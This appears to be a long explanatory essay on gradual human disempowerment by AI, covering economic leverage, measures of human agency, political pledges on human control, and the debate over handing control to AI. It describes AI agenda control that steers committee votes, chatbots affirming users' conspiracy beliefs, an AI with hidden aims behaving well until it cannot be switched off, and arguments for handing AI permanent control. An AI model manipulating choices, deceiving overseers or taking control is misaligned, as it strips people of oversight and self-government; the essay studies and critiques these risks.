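Davidson asks why the connections between the economy, culture and the state couldn't work in people's favour. All three serve people reasonably well now, so people with money might keep paying for culture that is good for them and electing governments that protect their money. One of the paper's authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way, and was most worried about the spread of the idea that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible. Neither side has evidence about which way the feedback would go. That probably depends on how much money and useful work people still have when the change begins.

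### What a job gives people besides income

Employment matters to this argument because workers can refuse to do work that others depend on. Employment figures don't measure this power. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts port workers and people in token jobs as equally employed, but only the port workers can stop a country's trade by striking.

To separate this leverage from income, imagine two countries in which every adult receives $50,000 a year. In one, the money is wages. In the other, AI does nearly all the work, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an equal share.

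| | Country living on wages | Country living on transfers |
|---|---|---|
| The government cancels an election | Nurses, port workers and tax officials can strike | AI keeps everything running, and people have nothing to withhold |
| Officials want to silence a critic | The critic can look for another employer | Officials can stop the payments |
| A family loses its savings | The family can earn more | The family has only its payments |
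| One group's income rises | Other groups need not lose anything | If the budget is fixed, other groups get less |

Household surveys would show the same incomes in both countries. Duvenaud likens people competing for a fixed budget to baby birds in a nest, where feeding one leaves less food for the others. In interview highlights published by the host, Wiblin, he adds that governments have had to let people move about freely so that they could go to work. A government that relied on AI instead of workers would not have this reason to allow free movement.

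The closest real cases are countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that governments funded by AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as some oil-funded governments have. It describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is an exaggeration, since both governments spend heavily on their citizens. But Saudis have little say in who governs them, which is closer to the worry about transfers.

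*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich countries tend to have a low labour share and a poor record on democratic freedom, but that Norway is a democracy and puts its oil profits into a public fund. Norway was already democratic when it found its oil, which suggests that democratic institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place first. But most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so we can't tell from Norway what happens when a state no longer needs its people's work or taxes.

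Duvenaud argues that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". Even terrible governments have usually kept most of their people alive because they needed them. But being needed does not make people free. Slave owners needed slaves, and North Korea's government needs its farmers.

### How voters might respond

People would probably object long before they had lost all their influence. Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, considers what would happen if AI destroyed many jobs while the economy boomed. Unlike in an ordinary recession, when the rich lose money too, voters would watch others get rich while they themselves were shut out. Hall thinks their anger might stop the boom.

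Hall predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on recent estimates that the US president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point shift in the vote would have been enough to reverse the 2024 election. The estimates come mostly from periods when output and employment fell together, so they may not apply if unemployment rises during a boom. The anger could also spread well beyond people who lose their jobs. Research by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues suggests that voters judge the national economy partly by how people like them are doing, so someone with a secure job may change their vote after a neighbour is laid off.

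By this rule, most of the loss could happen without a backlash. Only the extreme one of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios would raise unemployment past Hall's threshold. If companies replaced people slowly enough for most of them to find other work, voters might never get the shock that Hall expects to cause a backlash, even as people's work became less important.

Hall also doubts that AI companies can prevent a backlash by offering concessions in advance. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic has suggested similar funds and a tax on computing power. Hall compares these proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. Pressure from strikes and populist movements led to the New Deal of the 1930s, and he expects any lasting bargain over AI to come from conflict too.

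This history is a reason to bargain early. General Motors recognised the car workers' union in 1937 because it couldn't build cars while strikers occupied its plants. A strike at a fully automated plant would not have worked. Hall proposes agreements that take effect automatically, such as a commitment by AI companies to share profits if unemployment passes a set level. People could negotiate such an agreement while they still had leverage. But the trigger would have to cover more than unemployment, or it would miss the slow version of the problem.

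### Do votes, property and law protect people who aren't needed?

More than a third of American adults neither work nor look for work, and they keep their votes, property and legal rights. Politicians are especially careful not to offend pensioners. This is good evidence that people don't have to be productive to be safe.

But pensioners live in a society that still needs most adults. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The police officers and judges who protect a pensioner's house are also people with much the same interests. Pensioners are also more vulnerable than workers. One of the authors replied to Davidson that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Pensioners show that a society of workers can protect people whose work it doesn't need, but nobody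 has yet seen a society try to protect everyone this way.

Davidson's main objection is that if wages disappeared, the income from AI would still go to the owners of capital, who would be human. They could get AI to invest their money, and governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. He suggests that a government could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision each year. He accepts that most people might lose power to a small elite, but he can't see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose it as well if AI did what they wanted. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power to well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims people don't share.

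The authors answer that people can remain owners in name but lose the power that came with ownership. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet Duvenaud notes that it largely missed out on the new wealth. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that English kings lost power in a way that looks more like a takeover than a slow drift, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. The objection is fair, but the owners would have lost their power either way.

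Davidson's argument weakens the claim that every human would lose influence. But it offers little reassurance to most people, because they own little capital and, without wages, would have to rely on a government that no longer depended on their work. If a few hundred people made every important decision, society would have lost collective control even though humans were still in charge.

Voting has a similar weakness. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws, interpret them and explain what was possible. Voters could then replace the officials without changing how the government worked, just as the town with the housing system could replace its councillors without changing how housing worked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case the people nominally in charge would mostly approve its decisions.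 If it served one person instead, such as the president, that person would be close to a dictator. It seems better for a constitution to require the AI to obey courts and legislatures as well, but enforcing this would require people who could tell when the AI had disobeyed.

### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

If AI advisers could be perfectly faithful, each person might have one that followed politics, spotted threats to their interests and argued on their behalf. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that this would help but would not be enough, because companies and governments would have AI too.

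Kulveit gives the example of suing a large company. The company can already afford better lawyers, but its lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. When both sides use AI, the company can pay for a stronger model and let it work for longer. It can also run thousands of copies that share information and work towards one goal, while the AI representatives of a million citizens would each have different instructions. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

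Governments might not let people have completely loyal AI representatives. Most people agree that an AI system shouldn't help its user build a bomb, but Duvenaud asks whether a government would let it help organise a really effective protest. He thinks officials could end up with AI that does whatever they ask while everyone else has a restricted version.

Some of these arguments have good replies. A reader of Kulveit's post argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate far better than people do, which would reduce the companies' advantage. Another proposed a public system in which every citizen had an equally capable representative and all the representatives debated under fixed rules. Davidson adds that truthful advisers would warn powerful people if they were heading for disaster. But leaders often ignore good advice, and Duvenaud points out that people can see a war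 coming and still fail to prevent it.

Loyal AI would be most useful against losses that people don't notice. It could tell the housing applicants which rule had kept them waiting and help them write an appeal. It would do less for people who understood their position but had nothing to bargain with.

### Can societies refuse to replace people?

Duvenaud expects pressure to replace people wherever AI does important work better. A hospital, for example, would look reckless if it let a human operate when a machine was much safer. Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that kept its human staff would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that held back might fall behind in wealth and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues draw on work by Dafoe and MacInnes on how competition between states limits each state's choices. Duvenaud therefore expects voters to repeatedly elect politicians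 who promise to protect human jobs and then find that these politicians can't.

This pressure is stronger in some roles than in others. A country could insist on human jurors with little risk, because slower trials wouldn't give foreign rivals much advantage. Keeping people in charge of air defence would be far more dangerous if an enemy's systems reacted in milliseconds. Teaching, policing and tax collection fall between these extremes. A rich society could choose to pay more for human staff in such roles, as rich societies already pay for safe factories and clean rivers. These choices would preserve some leverage for people, as long as they still did real work in those jobs.

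Where a country would lose out by refusing, countries would have to act together. Davidson thinks this is feasible because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promises. One of the authors replied that even parties who would all gain from cooperating can fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Duvenaud says AI may make it much easier to negotiate and enforce agreements, but people may lose influence in the meantime, so the agreements might come too late to include them.

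Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it much better once it begins. This is the best reason not to adopt drastic measures now. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing yet, because each stage could leave more businesses and officials dependent on AI and fewer people able to object. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed a US bill to halt the building of AI data centres, according to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work.

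### Would people let it happen quietly?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual loss of control are unlikely because they omit most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, changes reinforce one another and almost nothing counteracts them. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

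Jedlička describes several ways in which events might take another course:

- **People organise.** English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.
- **Countries differ.** The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere in the same way.
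- **Close contact with AI divides people.** Some may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and resist it.

People may also react to advanced AI before it arrives. If enough of them believe that superintelligence is near, their reaction could change how companies develop AI or whether governments permit it. Jedlička calls such a turning point a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. Predictions of disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

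This is a strong objection to any scenario in which billions of people lose their influence without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly, and assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. The charge of determinism is less persuasive, because their argument depends on competition between companies and states, which are run by people who can make choices. Differences between countries could even add to the pressure to replace people, if the countries that did so faster became richer and better armed.

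The best reply is that resistance is likely but may not succeed. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect, and that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. British workers did eventually win the vote, legal unions and safer factories, but it took most of a century, during which the factories needed their labor.

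People could also lose control through conflict. Duvenaud argues that governments tolerate protest partly because most people have to be at work. If 30 or 40 percent of adults had their days free and AI to help them organise, he thinks governments would find the disruption unbearable and restrict protest. In his view, people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or a failure to control AI.

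The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than whether people resist at all. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. The studios gave way because they still needed people to write their scripts. Writers who waited until a studio could produce a good series without them would have much less bargaining power.

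## Can human agency be measured?

People can choose the right moment to resist only if they know how much influence they still have, and the monthly jobs report doesn't measure that. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted measure of how much decision-making people are losing to AI. Researchers have suggested several, but each covers only part of the problem.

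### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose many indicators to track. The most familiar is AI's share of GDP, which they want statisticians to report separately from the shares of labour and capital.

Statistics agencies are working on something close to this, a measure of AI's place in the economy. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that the US national accounts had no line item for AI in February 2026. In June, the director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis promised experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics is developing a similar account, but it can't yet fully isolate AI's effect on the economy, as its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*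 explains.

One obstacle is that existing statistical categories don't separate AI from other products. The tables behind US GDP distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws, but *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak) found no product category that covers only AI. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips, and it is debatable whether building a data centre counts as producing AI. According to *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* (Strassner), the updated international accounting standard makes AI a subcategory of computer software, which should help a little.

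Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, made their own estimate of about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, a little under 1 percent of GDP. They also estimated that AI output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. The share can stay small despite such growth because AI gets cheaper so quickly. If a company spent $1 million on AI in each of two years and got 27 times as much work in the second year, its spending would not raise AI's share of GDP.

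Even a perfect figure would measure an industry's size better than its influence. For example, the council with the AI housing system might pay $50,000 a year for software that decides where hundreds of families live.

Another proposed indicator, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, would be much more informative about control. But official surveys have concentrated on whether firms use AI at all, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) lists even that among the basic questions researchers need to answer properly. Just over 21 percent of US businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

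Tracking the decisions themselves would be difficult, and it is unclear whether anyone does it. If a company's board votes to close a factory because an AI forecast recommended it, the minutes will show that the directors decided. But whether AI "mainly" made the decision depends on how seriously the directors considered alternatives, and they may not know that themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Banks and AI companies can see some of these payments, but it is unclear whether anyone adds them up. A total would need a careful definition, because software has traded shares and bid for online advertising for years without anyone approving each transaction. People set the budget and can stop the spending, so a large total would not by itself mean they had lost control.

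Scholars already measure the complexity of legislation, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. In 2014 Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito compared parts of the US Code by their structure, language and cross-references. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. The center's data go back decades before ChatGPT, so researchers could look for a break in the trend. But tax law was hard to understand long before AI, and AI could draft a short, clear law that no legislator had thought about.

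A few groups publish sets of indicators. The best developed set is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic series and compares each with its own history. In July 2026 the lab rated two of the series as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. One of the two strong series was the share of income that goes to capital, which has been rising for years. The 12 series could show that the economy needs fewer workers, but they aren't designed to show who directs it. A small personal website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to cover cultural and social influence as well.

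### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, measure power over decisions directly. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into a joint decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

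They propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or roughly which groups can settle which decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many members have to agree
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

To illustrate how the metrics work, suppose a town committee has five members and decides by majority, so any three can settle a decision. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The town then starts giving seats to AI systems, each with a full vote.

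| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With one AI member, people still hold 80 percent of the seats, but only four of the ten minimal coalitions are all human. With two, the three remaining people can get their way without AI support only if they all agree. With three, the AI members can decide any vote if they vote together, and people can no longer win one without AI support. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so tracking only their size would miss this change.

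Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement, one of three ways they think AI could erode human agency. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the five original members retired and the town gave their work to software instead of replacing them, any two of the remaining three could settle a decision. All the minimal coalitions would still be human, but each would contain two people instead of three.

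The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI influences what people get to choose from. Suppose all five seats belong to people again, and the committee can afford one new project. Its members rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Pool | Library | Park |
| Two members | Library | Park | Pool |
| One member | Park | Pool | Library |

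In a straight vote between two projects, the pool beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the park by four to one, and the park beats the pool by three to two. An AI system with no vote sets the agenda, which pits two projects against each other and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between the library and the park, the final winner is the pool. If it is between the pool and the library, the final winner is the park, and if it is between the pool and the park, the final winner is the library. The system can therefore choose the result by choosing the order, even though everyone votes honestly and all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans.

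This trick works only when the group's preferences run in a circle, which the Marquis de Condorcet showed was possible in the eighteenth century. Leaving options out is simpler. If residents suggest 40 projects and the system shortlists three, the committee may never hear about one that all five members would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three routes for this reason. Human clerks can also manipulate an agenda, but councillors can usually question them, and a clerk rarely prepares agendas for many towns, as one AI system could.

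Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems influence which options reach people, because counting the human voters doesn't show this. One way would be to have a separate human team draw up shortlists for a random sample of cases and compare them with the AI system's.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A jury that has to be unanimous also meets this condition, because its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors, so the danger depends on who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux is concerned about a version in which AI systems have control and people can't regain it. The systems would have to agree to give power back, and by then people might lack the skills to use it. Removing AI from so many institutions would also be complex and expensive.

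To stay well away from that point, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers and outside evaluators already check new models for risks such as help with cyberattacks, and an agency audit could be added to those checks.

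### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, instead looked for signs that individuals were losing control of their own beliefs and choices. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

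Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is just scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about nature than they really do. Or the person might understand and value the forest, but let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates their view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

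The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers acknowledge that the method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
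| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs were more common than those with severe potential to distort their value judgements or actions. In the worst cases, Claude told users that they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Some users later regretted sending these messages, with typical complaints such as "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell it. The rates are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million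 conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were lower where users had acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to find out whether AI is disempowering people.

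These rates don't measure collective control. They count conversations, not people or decisions, so a minister asking about a new law counts the same as a teenager asking about a text message. They also come from one company's consumer product. The families on the housing list may never talk to the system that ranks them, so a study of conversations would miss its influence on their lives.

The definition also covers whether people understand their situation and act on their own values, rather than how much power they have over it. The researchers think that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. If citizens saw clearly that their votes no longer mattered, that would not count as a problem under this definition. The study is still a useful measure of whether chatbots are harming their users, and a monthly version covering all the large AI companies would be worth having for that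 reason.

### Why influence is hard to measure

To know how much influence someone has, we need to know what would have happened if they had wanted something else. If a housing officer approves 1,000 recommendations from an AI system in a row, the records look the same whether the system was right every time or the officer stopped reading the recommendations.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often belongs to whoever has the best information. On paper, the housing officer is a decisive coalition of one human, so an auditor using Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would find nothing wrong without looking at how the office really works. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines the same gap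 between formal and real authority for a whole country, though the paper is theoretical and isn't evidence that this is happening.

Delegation can also increase people's agency. Boudreaux told RAND that his has grown because AI lets him build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. He tries to write down his own ideas before consulting a model, since he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that programmers have not necessarily lost anything important if AI writes all their code. It also says that artists who use tools to realise a particular vision have more control over the result than people who prompt an image generator and pick from what comes out.

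Figures on how much people use AI can't show whether they are getting more done or have stopped making their own decisions. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine surveys with AI companies' usage records. The index would be valuable to economists, but a high score could mean either. Kulveit and colleagues list telling the two apart among their open research questions.

Researchers also disagree about how to count lost skills. *Who's in Charge?* argues that a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered, because the sailor can still go anywhere they want. Moon and Boudreaux would ask whether anyone on board could still find the way if the GPS failed. Both positions are reasonable, but the second matters more for collective control, because a society that has lost a skill can't easily stop relying on the technology that replaced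 it.

Any measure that affects budgets or reputations will tempt people to game it. If a government required officials to reject at least 5 percent of AI recommendations, they could reject a few trivial ones each week and approve the rest unread. A rule that most committee members must be human would be just as easy to satisfy by appointing people who always follow the AI's advice.

### A measure that most people could understand

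Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is the easiest to explain, but it is ambiguous. Two housing offices that each reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations have the same override rate, even if staff in one caught all 10 of the system's mistakes and staff in the other caught only 10 of 100.

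An auditor could tell the offices apart by planting mistakes, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. If the auditor slipped 50 obviously wrong recommendations into each office's work, staff in the first might stop 45 and staff in the second only 5. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. In undercover tests in 2015, US investigators reportedly got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that counting the bags searched would not have revealed.

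The share of planted mistakes that people stop is probably the easiest measure for a layperson to understand. A local newspaper could report that when the computer was wrong, housing staff stopped it 10 percent of the time, and readers wouldn't need to know what a decisive coalition is. This share would also be harder to game than an override rate if auditors kept the planted cases secret and chose the offices at random.

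A reader of the blog post objected that such tests find mainly the failures that auditors expect, and ignore the pressures that stop people from acting on what they notice. The housing officer might spot a mistake and sign anyway, to avoid a worse appraisal. An auditor could answer part of this objection by counting only the mistakes that staff stopped, not those they say they noticed.

Planted mistakes also can't test decisions that have no right answer, such as whether young families or the elderly should come first. For those, the council could vote to change the priority, see whether the waiting list changed as intended and how long this took, and then vote to restore the old priority.

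Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. Hospitals already practise working without computers in case of a power cut or cyberattack. A council could similarly switch off its housing system for a week and ask staff to run the list themselves. This would show whether the town could still do without the system, but it would delay some applications, so the council might start with one district.

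## Who should hold control, and could giving it to AI be a good outcome?

The right to order a town's housing system switched off for a week could belong to the council, a judge, the national government or the company that runs the software. Humans would be in control in all four cases, but the families on the waiting list might fare very differently. The demand that "humans must stay in control" doesn't specify which humans, what they control or whether they can reverse a decision later. Some people who work on AI reject the demand and think humanity might do better to hand control to an AI it had good reason to trust.

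### What politicians have promised

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

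So far this commits only Britain, and only to seeking an agreement. G20 declarations have no legal force, so even a signed compact would depend on each country passing its own laws. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so companies in Britain have no new duties yet. Disclosure and independent checks would be the most useful parts of a compact, because outsiders can find out whether a company let inspectors in. Human oversight is much easier to fake, because the housing officer who signs whatever the system recommends still counts as a human overseer on paper.

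Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A government that allows no opposition could keep that promise by giving a few party officials control of every important system.

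The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even in writing, "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of forty. The agreement Xi and Joe Biden reached in 2024 was narrow and included no means of checking it, but it did specify that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

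### Handing over control and replacing humanity

The best-known defence of giving control to AI is *Against Against Handover*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander separates two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humanity's expense. Handoverism puts human interests first and holds that giving control to aligned AI may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and notes that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

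A few people defend successionism. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role. Elon Musk has used the same word for humanity.

Alexander describes five forms that a handover could take. He calls them Night Watchman, Kemalist AI, Parliament of Angels, President Claude and God, names that suggest very different amounts of power. In Turkey, army officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's principles let elected governments rule but removed several that they thought had strayed. An AI in that role would rarely step in. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Someone could reasonably accept an AI that only stopped wars but refuse one that planned cities.

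In the God version, which Teslo thinks Alexander prefers, people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests instructing it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

### The case for handover

One argument for giving control to an AI is that it would make better decisions than people. People already defer to surgeons and pilots, who know more than they do, and human governments have a long record of avoidable wars and famines. If an AI judged every question better than people do, by people's own standards, every human veto would lead to a worse result.

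Another argument for handing control to AI is that there may be no stable alternative. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and feared human extinction more than handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea but thinks every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or would soon collapse.

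Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed one of these alternatives. People would use monitoring and other controls to stay in charge of AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones couldn't endanger the world. Barak concedes that this would fail on the current path, because AI is improving faster than the methods for controlling it. According to Mowshowitz, the plan needs a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

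The argument that AI would make better decisions would favour handover even in a peaceful world with plenty of time. The argument that handover would bring stability depends on competition, and would be much weaker if the leading countries could agree to limit AI and check each other's compliance. Someone who supports handover only for stability should therefore favour a workable agreement to slow AI development over handover.

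### What people would lose under a kind ruler

Teslo's main objection is that even a successful handover would end self-government. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or how people would still be useful to one another.

A supporter of handover could reply that if Teslo is right about how much people value governing themselves, an aligned AI would want them to be able to do so. It might therefore leave most decisions to them and step in only to prevent disasters.

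An old philosophical argument, made by Philip Pettit among others, answers this reply. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master permits it. People who governed themselves under a godlike AI would be unfree for the same reason. If they could overrule the AI on everything that mattered, they would be free in Pettit's sense, but they would not have handed over control.

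Reasonable people disagree about how much this freedom is worth. A parent whose child has an incurable disease might happily give up a vote that has never changed an election in exchange for a cure. But the parent may not have to choose, since a society could use AI to develop medicines without letting it govern. People would have to give up control only for benefits that depend on AI being in charge, as an end to war might.

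Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, connects the God version with much smaller losses. A talk he had looked forward to had slides full of text that Claude had obviously written. A friend had Claude optimise a computer-controlled run through Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and set a world record after a couple of days. Both gave Zhou the same feeling as Alexander's proposal. Zhou's friend chose the goal and got what he wanted, so his example is weak evidence of lost control, but it shows that people can care about doing something themselves as well as about the result.

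### Whose consent would count

Teslo also asks where most of humanity would get to agree to this. Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. If "our" means a few hundred employees of one company, they would be choosing a ruler for eight billion people.

A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but if 60 percent of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults voted yes, about 2.3 billion would still get a ruler they had rejected. Ordinary elections also impose a winner on the losers, who accept it partly because they can win the next one. A permanent handover would remove that chance, and people born later would never have had a vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that is the reason for respecting people's choices. The same reasoning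 applies to a society that votes to hand over control permanently.

Supporters of handover can answer that nobody has consented to the alternatives either. Voters have never approved the race to build superintelligence, and they would not have agreed to a war or dictatorship that resulted from it. This is a fair point, but it makes the lack of consent an objection to the race as well as to handover, and doesn't give the people who are ahead permission to proceed with either.

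### Could anyone know that an AI was benevolent?

Alexander would trust an AI if people had established that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, so she can accept his reasoning and still reject his conclusion.

Part of the difficulty is error rates. Suppose companies built 1,000 godlike AI systems, half of them benevolent, and had a test that passed 99 percent of the benevolent systems and only 10 percent of the others.

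| | Built | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 500 | 495 |
| Not benevolent | 500 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 545 |

A system that passed would still have a 9 percent chance of not being benevolent (50 out of 545). That risk might be acceptable for a government that voters could dismiss after four years, but with a permanent ruler it would be a risk of losing everything. A second test would help only if it caught systems that had fooled the first, and an AI clever enough to recognise one test could probably recognise another.

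A long trial period has a similar weakness. An AI with hidden aims would have every reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so its good behaviour before the handover would be poor evidence of how it would act afterwards. No program can check an AI's intentions step by step the way Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

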